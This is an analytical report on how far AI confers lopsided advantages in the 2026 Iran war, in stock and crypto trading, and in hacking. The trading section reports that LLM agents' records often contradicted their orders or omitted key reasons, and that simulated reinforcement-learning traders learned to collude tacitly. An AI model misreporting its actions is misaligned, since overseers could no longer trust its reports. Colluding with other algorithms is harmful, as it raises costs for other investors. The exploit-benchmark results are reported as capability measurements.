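The campaign's three military goals were to weaken Iran's ballistic missiles, drones and navy, along with the industries that supply them, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Cooper told the Senate in May that his forces had met all three goals and destroyed 90 per cent of Iran's defence industry.

Army Times' *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated* (2026) describes a New York Times report that contradicts part of this. The Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed Iran still had about 70 per cent of its pre-war missiles and access to a similar share of its mobile launchers. Cooper said the published numbers were wrong but wouldn't discuss the intelligence. Both accounts could be largely true, since a country can lose its missile factories and keep the missiles it already has.

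Destroying most of an enemy's weapons may not be enough, as Iran's naval mines show. Cooper said that American forces had eliminated about 90 per cent of Iran's more than 8,000 mines, which would leave roughly 800. Iran had restricted traffic through the strait partly by threatening to use mines, and shipowners and insurers have to take that threat seriously even if only 800 remain.

The political results were weaker. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son replaced him. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Senator Jack Reed told Cooper that the regime was intact, its nuclear material was still in place and the strait was closed (*To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Central Command*, transcript, 2026). The two governments signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but by late November talks had stalled and they were still exchanging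 occasional strikes (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

CBS News' *Live Updates* describes the situation on 4 December. Iran said it wouldn't reopen the strait until the United States met seven conditions. A British naval monitoring centre had recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in November, and oil cost over 30 per cent more than before the war. President Trump said an American blockade of Iranian ports was working well enough to make a deal unnecessary. CENTCOM estimated in November that the blockade had blocked more than $30 billion of Iranian oil exports. The United States may still get more of what it wants, but through economic pressure, which doesn't depend on fast targeting.

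Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that commanders use these systems to produce as many targets as possible, but that the systems don't assess whether hitting more targets wins a war. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, and about 120 were children. The United States has not disclosed whether AI was involved. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its investigation.

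Public knowledge of the Minab school strike comes mainly from a Bloomberg report based on anonymous officials. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it that way. For years, satellite images had shown separate walls, entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database.

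Several safeguards then failed. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven had helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had reviewed the site. The Pentagon had reduced those teams. The officials also said some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there's no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added tools that look for such inconsistencies.

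Other officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Nothing published so far shows that an AI system picked the school. The accounts agree that the information was wrong, and a faster system gives people less time to notice such errors. A hurried staff without AI could have made the same mistake, but it would probably have prepared fewer targets.

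### Ukraine and Biddle's argument

Iran had no way to match American targeting. In Ukraine, however, both sides use drones and AI, and neither has gained a decisive edge from them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) attributed this to imitation. For example, Russia quickly copied Ukraine's home-made attack drones, so neither side kept much of an advantage.

Stephen Biddle, whose work Scharre cites, gives a broader explanation in *Military Power* (2004). He argues that *force employment*, meaning how an army uses its soldiers and weapons, matters more than the quality of the weapons. Since the First World War, firepower has been able to destroy almost anything that moves in the open. Troops survive by spreading out, using cover, combining infantry with tanks and artillery, and keeping reserves behind the front. An army that does this well is much less vulnerable to better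 weapons than one that does it badly.

One of Biddle's cases is Operation Goodwood in Normandy in 1944, in which British forces with far more tanks and control of the air failed to break through a deep German defence. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Biddle argues that Coalition technology was so effective in the 1991 Gulf War because poorly trained Iraqi troops made mistakes that exposed them to it, and that it would have achieved much less against a skilled army. On this view, AI would help most against incompetent opponents, and an army would gain more from training its soldiers than from a better AI model.

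The wars Biddle counted were mostly between opponents with similar technology, so they are weak evidence about the much wider gap that Aschenbrenner expects AI to open. AI could also improve force employment. Coordinating infantry, drones, jamming and artillery is hard mainly because so much has to happen at the right moment, and software that helped a poorly trained army do it would narrow the skill gap that Biddle thinks is decisive. The DASH experiments found a similar effect for crews doing unfamiliar work.

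Biddle's argument also depends on soldiers being able to hide. If cheap sensors and AI could find every dispersed squad, spreading out would protect soldiers less. One of the main questions in a RAND report is whether they can.

### RAND's four competitions

Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, break war into four contests and ask how AI would change each.

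Armed forces have long had to choose between a few excellent weapons and many ordinary ones. Burdette and colleagues think AI favours quantity. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training. An air force can store it for years like a missile and accept losing it.

AI can combine data from many sensors to find targets faster, but it can also coordinate deception. Burdette and colleagues imagine "fog-of-war machines" that move decoys, send fake radio traffic and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. They also argue that finders can't be sure of winning, because combining reports from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can always do it quickly. For example, if three sensors each detect 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10<sup>36</sup> ways to match up their reports. Finders may still locate most of the enemy, though, because approximate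 methods often work well in practice.

*Centralised against decentralised command.* Burdette and colleagues expect armies to keep *mission command*, in which senior officers set the goal and local ones decide how to reach it. They don't expect AI to let a single headquarters run everything or to let small units run themselves, because headquarters and the units at the front each know things the other doesn't, and more capable AI at either end doesn't remove that gap.

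*Cyber offence against cyber defence.* They think AI will help defenders of military networks in the long run.

According to the report's key findings, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, the United States should not assume that adopting AI first will give it an unassailable lead. If the intelligence estimate is right, Iran's remaining launchers are some evidence that hiding works. The missile specialist Fabian Hoffmann thought that image recognition had made launchers easier to find and might explain American success against them. His view and the estimate could both be right if Iran dug out or repaired many launchers afterwards.

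### Lanchester's square law

RAND's case for quantity uses a formula from the First World War. Suppose A aircraft fight B drones. Each aircraft destroys α drones a minute, and each drone destroys β aircraft a minute:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

As the battle goes on, αA² and βB² both shrink at the rate 2αβAB, so the difference between them stays constant. The side that starts with the larger value will still have forces left when the other has none. A side's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, a result called Lanchester's square law after the engineer Frederick Lanchester.

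Doubling a force's numbers makes it four times as strong, while doubling the quality of each unit makes it only twice as strong. Doubling quality therefore has the same effect as fielding 1.41 (the square root of 2) times as many units. If AI made every aircraft in an air force three times as effective, an enemy could cancel the gain by fielding 1.73 times as many aircraft.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives an example from RAND. An air force has 300 fighters, each nine times as lethal as an enemy drone, and the enemy has 950 drones. The fighters' strength is 300² × 9, or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each 50 times as lethal as a drone, would do worse. Its strength would be 100² × 50, or 500,000, and about 630 drones would survive. Each of the 100 aircraft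 would have to be about 90 times as lethal as a drone for the fleet to draw.

The nine-to-one figure comes from 1945, when the German Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. Burdette and colleagues think that ratio is about the best anyone can expect against a capable enemy. They also estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. At those prices, the 950 drones would cost as much as about 200 J-20s, a third less than the fleet they beat.

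The square law assumes that every unit can reach the enemy and that survivors can switch to a new target at once. If the battle breaks up into separate duels, numbers count only once, and both results reverse:

| Battle | Square law | Separate duels (quality × number) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 aircraft, 9 times as good, against 950 drones | 810,000 against 902,500, so the drones win | 2,700 against 950, so the aircraft win |
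| 100 aircraft, 50 times as good, against 950 drones | 500,000 against 902,500, so the drones win | 5,000 against 950, so the aircraft win |

RAND's example is about air combat, which hasn't followed the square law in practice. Records from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific air war and Korea don't show the benefit from massing aircraft that the law predicts. Those battles were between human pilots who often lost sight of one another. Networked drones that share targets might come closer to Lanchester's assumptions, but no battle has tested this.

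If the 950 drones instead arrive in two equal waves, the 300 fighters beat both waves and have about 200 aircraft left. If the better aircraft can fire from beyond the drones' reach, β is zero, so the drones' strength is also zero, however many there are. American bombers over Iran were closer to this case than to an even exchange of fire.

For missile and drone raids, *Drones and the Changing Character of War* pairs Lanchester's laws with the salvo equations, in which a defence can stop a certain number of weapons at once and the rest get through. If a city can stop 40 drones an hour, a raid of 40 achieves nothing and a raid of 60 gets 20 through, so sending 50% more drones can turn a failed raid into one that does serious damage. The Marine Corps Association's *Exquisite and Insufficient* found that Russia's Shahed raids on Ukraine became more effective as they grew. But Ukraine also expanded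 its defences, so most of the drones still don't get through.

A March 2026 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, also uses the square law to argue for large drone swarms, according to the U.S. Army War College. If both sides draw the same lesson, which side has more drones will depend on factories, parts and supply lines rather than AI.

### How much of the advantage came from AI

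Nobody has published a breakdown of what AI contributed in Iran, but a simple model helps to separate its contribution from that of the aircraft and missiles. Suppose a staff can prepare 100 targets a day by hand, while its aircraft and missiles can hit 400. If AI lets the staff prepare 1,000, the force can still hit only 400, so a tenfold gain in planning becomes a fourfold gain in strikes. A country that could hit only 10 targets a day would gain no extra strikes. Maven is an advantage multiplier in this sense, and the United States already had an unusually large capacity to strike.

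CENTCOM's list of forces includes three kinds of heavy bomber, stealth fighters, jamming aircraft and Patriot missile defences. New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury* adds carrier groups and the cyber and space attacks that weakened Iran's defences and command systems. Control of the air let American aircraft keep returning. The more than 13,000 strikes used up an enormous quantity of weapons. Satellites, drones and intercepted messages supplied the information that Maven sorted.

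CSIS says that the first day's 1,000 targets were ten times what was possible before Maven. That would credit the software with 900 of them, which is probably too many, because staff can prepare targets before a war starts. According to the Pentagon, Cooper attributed the campaign's results to months of careful planning. A staff that prepared only 20 targets a day by hand would have 1,000 after 50 days. AI should matter much more for targets that appear or move during the war, such as mobile launchers, because nobody can prepare those in advance.

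AI also did work other than choosing targets. The analyst Scott Bade says in GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* that most of the Pentagon's AI goes into maintenance, supply and moving equipment, the jobs Goldfarb and Lindsay thought would suit it best. Iran also attacked the kind of infrastructure AI depends on. Stanley told Congress that its drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war.

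AI therefore probably accounts for most of the saving in staff time and the faster warnings, a smaller share of the strikes, and very little of the damage each strike did. Its share might be larger against an enemy that could shoot back. Iran couldn't threaten most of the aircraft that bombed it, so hitting a target an hour later usually did the United States little harm. In a war between two forces with long-range missiles and good sensors, the side that found the other's launchers an hour earlier might destroy them before they fired.

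## Trading: whether AI earns more than the market

Trading should be the cleanest test of whether AI gives a lopsided advantage, because anyone can compare a fund's profit with what the whole market earned over the same months. There is no such comparison for the Iran war, which nobody can refight without Maven. Traders also get feedback every day, measured in money, and a fund can repeat a small edge thousands of times. Trading well is still very hard, because a trader profits only by knowing or doing something that the price doesn't already reflect, and other traders are trying to do the same thing first.

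So far, AI models trading on public information have not shown that they can beat the market. A few secretive firms that trade by computer have beaten it for long periods, but outsiders don't know how much newer AI now contributes to their returns.

### Why prices leave some profit

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices can't reflect all available information. If they did, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so investors would stop doing research, and prices would no longer reflect what it finds. The market should settle where the profit from research roughly covers its cost. If studying a company costs $100,000 a year, funds will keep studying it as long as they expect to make at least that much from the research.

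AI makes research cheaper. If only one fund has a cheap AI analyst, it can keep the profit it used to spend on human analysts. If every fund has one, more funds will study each company, prices will become more accurate, and the profit will shrink towards the lower cost of research. Better AI for everyone should therefore make the market harder to beat.

Ways to beat the market also become less profitable after researchers publish them. Finance journals have described many "anomalies", which are patterns in past returns that standard theory doesn't explain, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep rising. In 2016 the economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 of them. Compared with the years the original researchers had studied, returns were 26 per cent lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. The drop before publication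 suggests that some of the original profit was luck. The further drop probably came from investors who read the papers and traded on them. A language model that gets its trading ideas from published research therefore starts with patterns that have, on average, already lost more than half their returns.

### What a small edge is worth

A trader with an edge can use it only on a limited scale, because a big buyer takes the cheapest shares on offer first and then has to pay more for the rest. This effect, called price impact, makes the cost per dollar traded grow roughly with the square root of the order's size. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) describes this as one of the most robust regularities discovered in finance in the last 30 years, and Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*, tested it across the whole Tokyo stock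 exchange.

In a simple version, a trader who places an order of size Q expects to make:

profit = Q × (e − σ√(Q/V))

Here e is the edge, meaning the price rise that the trader correctly expects on average, σ is the stock's daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price move) and V is the value of the shares traded in a day. Suppose σ is 2 per cent, V is $1 billion and e is 20 basis points (0.2 per cent).

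| Order, as a share of the day's trading | Cost per dollar (basis points) | Kept per dollar (basis points) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% ($1 million) | 6.3 | 13.7 | $1,370 |
| 0.44% ($4.4 million) | 13.3 | 6.7 | $2,960 |
| 1% ($10 million) | 20 | 0 | $0 |
| 2% ($20 million) | 28.3 | −8.3 | −$16,600 |

The most profitable order is (2e/3σ)² of the day's trading volume, or 0.44 per cent. At that size, price impact takes two-thirds of the edge and the trader keeps 6.7 basis points. Selling the shares again would also move the price. If that cost as much as buying, the most profitable order would be a quarter as big.

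Better prediction raises profit steeply. If the edge doubles to 40 basis points, the trader can place an order four times as large and earn twice as much per dollar traded, so the profit rises eightfold, to about $23,700. This supports the view that a lead in AI will produce outsized gains. But the larger order is still under 2 per cent of the day's trading, so a trader with twice the edge remains a small part of the market.

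The same formula shows what an AI would need to make $50 billion on the markets in a month. If it traded 100 such stocks on each of 21 days, it would need an edge of about 4 per cent a day on every one, twice a typical day's move. It would also have to buy nearly 1.8 times each stock's normal daily volume. Trading more stocks, along with bonds and currencies, would raise the limit on profits, but the fund's own effect on prices would still hold them back long before it owned the economy.

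Competition shrinks the profit much faster. Suppose ten funds find the same 20-point edge and each places its most profitable order given what the others are doing. Together they would buy about 0.9 per cent of the day's trading volume, and their price impact would use up nearly all of the edge. Each fund would make about $86, compared with $2,960 for a fund that had the edge to itself.

### Look-ahead bias

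Traders usually check a strategy with a backtest, which replays past prices and calculates what the strategy would have earned. *Look-ahead bias* happens when the test uses information from after a trading decision, which makes the strategy look better than it is.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, gives an example from 2026 of a rule that bought a stock for a day after a headline about good results or a raised forecast, and bet against it after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points a trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, as many backtests do, and traded from one day's close to the next. When Wang instead replayed each headline at the minute of publication and traded from the next morning's opening price, the same rule lost 6.7 basis points a trade.

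The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market had closed. If a company announces excellent results at 16:05, matching headlines to prices by date lets the rule buy at the 16:00 price, five minutes before the announcement. Trades on those headlines seemed to earn 103 basis points each. When the rule traded the next morning instead, the price had already moved and the trades lost 8 basis points each.

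Language models bring a second kind of look-ahead bias, because they may remember what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the real ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended.

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) suggests that models can trade much better in a test when they remember the period it covers. Benhenda had models pick among five famous technology stocks. Over six months of 2021, which its training data covered, DeepSeek 3.2 beat a strategy of buying and holding all five by 21 percentage points. Over the second half of 2024, after its training data ended, it trailed that strategy by 1 point. Models whose data stopped in January 2020 did about equally well in both periods.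 Five stocks and two periods are a small sample, and Wang found a much weaker effect. Wang's agents earned only 1.3 points more when they could see the real names and dates than when these were hidden, mostly because they held more stock. The size of the bias from memory probably depends on how famous the stocks are and how the test uses the model.

### 91 runs without a significant edge

Wang built a benchmark, rta-bench-1, to remove both problems and to separate skill from market movements, since a trader can make money in a good year just by holding stocks. *Alpha* is the return left after subtracting what came from exposure to the market and to investing styles, such as a preference for fast-growing companies.

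Six models from four companies traded 56 large American stocks in three periods, starting each time with an imaginary $100,000. After every fifth trading day, each model received prices, indicators and headlines and placed its orders. The simulator carried these out at the next morning's prices and included trading costs. Wang ran each period with real and with disguised stock names, for 91 runs in total.

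| Period | S&P 500 fund | Range of the models' average returns, names hidden | Simple trend-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 11 November (rising) | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% |
| 2022 (falling) | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% |
| 2020 (crash and rebound) | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% |

The models beat the market in 2022 because they kept more than half of their money out of stocks. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the market and to investment styles made up 78 per cent of the return, with gains and losses both counted as positive amounts.

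A single run could easily fail to show real skill, because with about a year of daily results, an alpha would have to reach roughly 14 per cent a year to stand out from chance. The average over all the runs is better evidence. It was −2.3 per cent a year, with a margin of error from −4.7 to +0.1, so an average edge above about 0.1 per cent a year is unlikely.

The individual trades support the same conclusion. Wang scored 9,101 purchases and sales by how the stock did against the market over the next five days, then compared them with random stocks from the same industry on the same day. A run with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the models' runs ranked at the 54th. The five actively trading models favoured stocks with good news, but good news had almost no relation to the following week's returns. Two of the models traded about as well when Wang removed the headlines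 or replaced them with headlines about the wrong company.

The models also timed the 2020 crash badly. They had 69 per cent of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14 per cent at the bottom and only 42 per cent at the end of June, after most of the recovery. They were much better at following instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30 per cent in cash in uncertain markets, its stock holdings fell by 30 percentage points on average, and fell in all six comparisons.

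The benchmark did not include the strongest models. The six tested ranged from a very small open-weight model to mid-sized commercial ones, and each got one reply per decision, with no tools or long-term memory. The benchmark also covered only the largest American companies, whose news reaches prices fastest. Wang notes earlier research in which GPT's ratings of headlines predicted later price moves, especially for small companies. The result is strong evidence about ordinary models reading public news about large companies, but much weaker evidence about a fund with better models and its own data.

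### Stronger models

*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a task closer to a professional researcher's job. Each model wrote a program to rank 3,042 Chinese stocks, could test up to five versions on data from 2022 and 2023, and then had to commit to one. The benchmark ran that program on 2024 data and bought the 75 stocks it ranked highest.

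The models made 38 attempts, including runs with different settings for how long they reasoned. Thirteen made money, and one beat the market's 17.1 per cent return by 1.4 percentage points. Qian and colleagues write in their summary that no model beat the market, but their results include that one. A single narrow win among 38 attempts could easily be luck. Models released in 2026 had probably read about 2024 in training, which should have helped them if it had any effect.

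The models had some skill at ranking stocks. But for six of the nine, the best returns came from stocks they ranked in the second or third tenth of the list, while the strategy bought only those at the very top. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of the nine mainly by staying out of the market on 75 per cent of days. It missed a fall of about 30 per cent early in the year and most of the recovery, and ended with a gain of 10.7 per cent.

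A strategy called Kepler-1 gained 93 per cent in the same test, but the result isn't convincing because Einsia AI, which built the strategy, is also the company behind the benchmark and holds its hidden data.

More reasoning didn't reliably help either, since six of the nine models did best at less than their highest setting. The choice of model also mattered little in a separate test. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, gave Claude Fable 5 and two cheaper Qwen models the same 416 situations from real trading sessions. On average, all three fell short of the best possible result by about 264 basis points, with no measurable difference between them. The test cost $204 to run with Claude Fable 5 and $8 with one of the Qwen models. Both tests gave the models far less to work with than a professional firm would, and neither shows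 what a top model could do with years of private data. But if trading were limited mainly by general intelligence, the stronger models should have started to pull ahead.

### Contests with live prices

Several groups have let models trade in real time, so that the models cannot have seen the prices in advance. One such test is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1 and described in a Bloomberg report reprinted by ThinkAdvisor. Eight leading models traded American technology stocks in four two-week contests, with $10,000 each per contest. Six of the 32 results were profitable, and together the models lost about a third of the money. The best result came from Grok 4.20, which made 158 trades, while a Qwen model given the same instructions made 1,418.

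That much trading is expensive. If each trade cost only 0.02 per cent of the account, 1,418 of them would use up about a quarter of it.

The University of Hong Kong ran a longer test, mostly in currencies. Ten models started with $100,000 each in April 2026 and traded for six weeks. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports returns from +9.9 per cent for Qwen to −15.1 per cent for DeepSeek, although it lists Kimi as the best performer in one passage. The models that traded most did not earn the most, and those that did best in the school's earlier reasoning tests did not always do best here.

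Results like these don't reliably rank the models by skill, because luck alone can produce large differences. Suppose ten traders have no skill, and each account has a volatility of 20 per cent a year, about that of a broad stock market in a turbulent year. Over six weeks, the best would on average be up about 10 per cent and the worst down about 10 per cent. The range in Hong Kong wasn't much wider, and some of those models used borrowed money, which magnifies both gains and losses.

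The number of years needed to distinguish a trading edge from luck is roughly (2 × volatility ÷ edge)². For an account with a volatility of 20 per cent and a true edge of 10 per cent a year, that is 16 years. A fund that spreads its money over thousands of small bets and cancels out the market's movements might bring its volatility down to 5 per cent, and with the same edge it would need only one year. Two-week contests are too short to show which AI model is the best investor, though they can show that the models trade too much and lose money to trading costs, because that happens every day.

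Contests also tend to produce a winner even when no entrant has skill. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 contests and found that at least one model made money in each, but the median model was profitable in only two.

Some models have beaten the market over longer periods. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AStockArena*, had 13 models trade ten Chinese stocks in simulated accounts for 82 trading days. Returns ran from −3.6 per cent to +10.8 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for buying and holding all ten. Claude Opus 4.5 came first. But Liu and colleagues found a problem in the records at 73 per cent of the points where models traded, such as a report that didn't match the order or a reason that left out important facts. Claude Opus 4.5 had one at 68 per cent of them, which would make it hard for a fund to trust its profit.

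The largest live record of AI trading is also the least encouraging. Barton and colleagues followed two groups of AI agents that ordinary users had set up to trade cryptocurrency products. In the first group, 3,505 agents traded "memecoins" with real money for 21 days in early 2026, paying a 2.3 per cent fee on every swap, and 16 per cent of them finished in profit. The second group traded mostly with imaginary money at live prices. Over four days in August, it made money on 41 per cent of its trades, compared with 50 per cent for a sample of human retail traders, and it would have lost money even without fees. The agents typically borrowed to make their bets five times larger, in both calm and volatile markets.

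### Funds that beat the market

The best evidence that computers can beat the market is the record of Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund. According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm, the fund earned an average of about 66 per cent a year before fees and 39 per cent after fees from 1988 to 2018. Luck can't plausibly explain returns that high over thirty years. Jim Simons, the mathematician who founded the firm, died in 2024, and Duprey (2026), in *The Greatest Fund Ever?*, argues that the fund remains successful without him.

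Medallion built its record with statistical models of prices, decades before language models existed. It shows that a group with better data, methods and people can hold a very large advantage for a generation. But the advantage is limited in size. The firm has kept the fund to around $10 billion by paying out profits instead of reinvesting them all, which is consistent with the square-root law. At that size, a 66 per cent return is $6.6 billion a year, a tiny share of the value of the world's stock markets.

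Renaissance's funds for outside investors do much less well than Medallion. News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026) reports that one had gained 4.5 per cent by the end of July 2026 and another 14 per cent. Other computer-driven funds on its list gained between 5.4 and 23.7 per cent. If Medallion's methods worked at any scale, the firm would presumably use them for its outside investors too.

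Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's biggest hedge fund firms, has a fund in which machine learning makes most of the decisions. The figures below come from Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say* and NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025*. The S&P 500 figure for 2025 comes from 陳's *受惠強勁美股！橋水旗艦基金2025年大漲33% 表現大勝同業*, a Chinese-language summary of a Reuters report.

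| | 2025 | 2026, to late September | Both periods together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater's AI-run fund | 11% | 16.4% | 29% |
| Bridgewater's flagship fund | 34% | 18.4% | 59% |
| S&P 500 | 17% | 11.5% | 30% |
| Average hedge fund | – | 7.25% | – |

The AI-run fund did about as well as the American stock market and much worse than the firm's flagship fund. Matching the market is respectable, because the AI-run fund also trades in other markets and may have taken less risk, but we can't tell from returns alone whether it has any alpha. The comparison with the flagship doesn't settle the question either, because the flagship had earned less than 3 per cent a year between 2012 and 2024.

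There is some evidence that AI helps human fund managers. In a 2024 working paper, *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Jinfei Sheng and colleagues used funds' trades to infer which ones relied on generative AI after ChatGPT appeared. Hedge funds that adopted it earned 2 to 4 percentage points a year more than similar funds that didn't, after adjusting for risk. Other kinds of investment company got no such benefit, and the gains depended on having staff who knew how to use AI. The advantage was lopsided, since it went to firms that were already sophisticated, but it was modest, and adopters may have differed from other funds in ways the study couldn't measure.

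A fund that bets on AI companies is different from a fund run by AI. Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, had grown to $45 billion before it lost 67 per cent in July 2026, when semiconductor shares fell and lenders demanded their money back, according to News Anyway, citing CNBC. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* attributes the loss to heavy borrowing. The loss isn't evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecasts about AI, but it shows that a strong view of the future does little to protect a trader who can't survive a bad month.

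### Whether a working strategy would stay secret

Public tests may understate how well AI can trade. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues in the Bloomberg report that when trading by language models starts to work, "you will not hear about it for a while". Somebody who finds a profitable strategy will use it instead of publishing it, so published results will come disproportionately from strategies that don't work. Izydorczyk also thinks the models do badly because the methods of the best trading firms never appear in their training data. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same agents would do better inside a top hedge fund, with private research and faster trading.

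This is a good reason not to treat the benchmarks as proof that AI can't beat the market, but a weaker reason to believe that somebody's AI already beats it by a wide margin. Medallion kept its methods secret for decades, but people in finance knew it was making huge profits. A firm whose AI earned far more than that would have trouble hiding its profits from its banks, its tax authority and the traders on the losing side, though a modest edge could stay hidden for years.

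Benchmarks may also miss ways AI helps without trading by itself. Banks and funds already use it to read news and draft research. Intelligent Alpha, a firm that sells an AI-driven fund, tested ten models on predicting the direction of company earnings estimates, and the best was right 68 per cent of the time in late 2025. Those predictions would be valuable only if other investors expected something else, because otherwise the price would already reflect them.

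### Algorithms that learn not to compete

The ten funds that found the same edge would each make about $296 instead of $86 if each bought only a tenth of what a fund would buy if it had the edge to itself. But any one of them could then earn more by buying extra, so an informal agreement to limit orders tends to break down, and an explicit one may be illegal.

Trading algorithms may be able to collude without anyone agreeing to it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a 2025 working paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several well-informed traders used reinforcement learning. Without communicating or being instructed to cooperate, the algorithms learned to trade less aggressively on their information, and they earned more than they would have under competition.

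*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how markets work, describes two ways this happens. In the first, the algorithms trade cautiously until the price suggests that one of them has traded too aggressively, then all trade aggressively for a while. This punishment makes it unprofitable to abandon caution, but it works only where prices aren't already very efficient. The second requires no strategy. An algorithm loses money on an aggressive trade through bad luck and stops making such trades too early. If all the algorithms learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, which keeps profits high even in an efficient market.

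The columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves rule out any agreement or intent (Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*). The distinction matters in court, but other investors would be worse off either way, since prices would carry less information and trading would cost more. A better reason to doubt the result is that it comes from a simulation with a few similar traders. In a real market, a newcomer could profit from the opportunities that the algorithms left by trading cautiously.

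If the effect exists in real markets, it would change who gains from AI. Competition normally passes most of the benefit of better research on to everyone through more accurate prices. Algorithms that hold back would let AI-equipped firms as a group keep more of that benefit at everyone else's expense, without any one of them pulling ahead of the others.

Similar algorithms can also make the same mistake at the same time. In Barton and colleagues' first group, every agent ran on the same Qwen model, and 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same memecoin within an hour on 1 March. Anyone who had worked out how the model chose its trades could have bought the coin first and sold it to the agents.

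## Hacking: what AI can do and whom it favours

AI has made much clearer progress at hacking than at trading. In April 2026 the best model could sometimes take over a practice network with almost no defences. By December two models could take over a hardened one every time they finished an attempt. It is harder to say who benefits, because attackers and the engineers who repair flaws can use the same model to find them.

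An attack has four stages. First, somebody finds a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets a user do something its programmers didn't intend. Somebody then writes an *exploit*, working code that uses the flaw to make the system do what the attacker wants. Next, the attacker moves from the first machine through the rest of the network, gaining more access along the way. Finally, the attacker does something that matters to the victim, such as stealing designs or cutting off electricity. A group that knows of many flaws can't use them to break in without exploits, and a group that controls a whole network may still achieve little.

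### Finding flaws and writing exploits

In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release generally. It first gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software. Some people thought the company was exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a large jump in the model's ability to write exploits, but couldn't tell how much it had improved at finding flaws.

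Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. Its lead over rivals was smaller, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the line.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own results on two of these tests. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and several other browsers. Mythos Preview wrote exploits that took full control of that software for 21 of them. The only other model on the scoreboard to do this succeeded twice, using its developer's own tools. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and gives a model two hours for each, with some standard protections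 switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Epoch AI thinks only about 580 of the 898 flaws allow this kind of attack, which would mean Mythos Preview succeeded on about a quarter of those.

Anthropic has an interest in these numbers, but university researchers led the work on both benchmarks, and the ExploitBench team checked its results. The lead on that test didn't last long, as OpenAI reported a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra later in the year.

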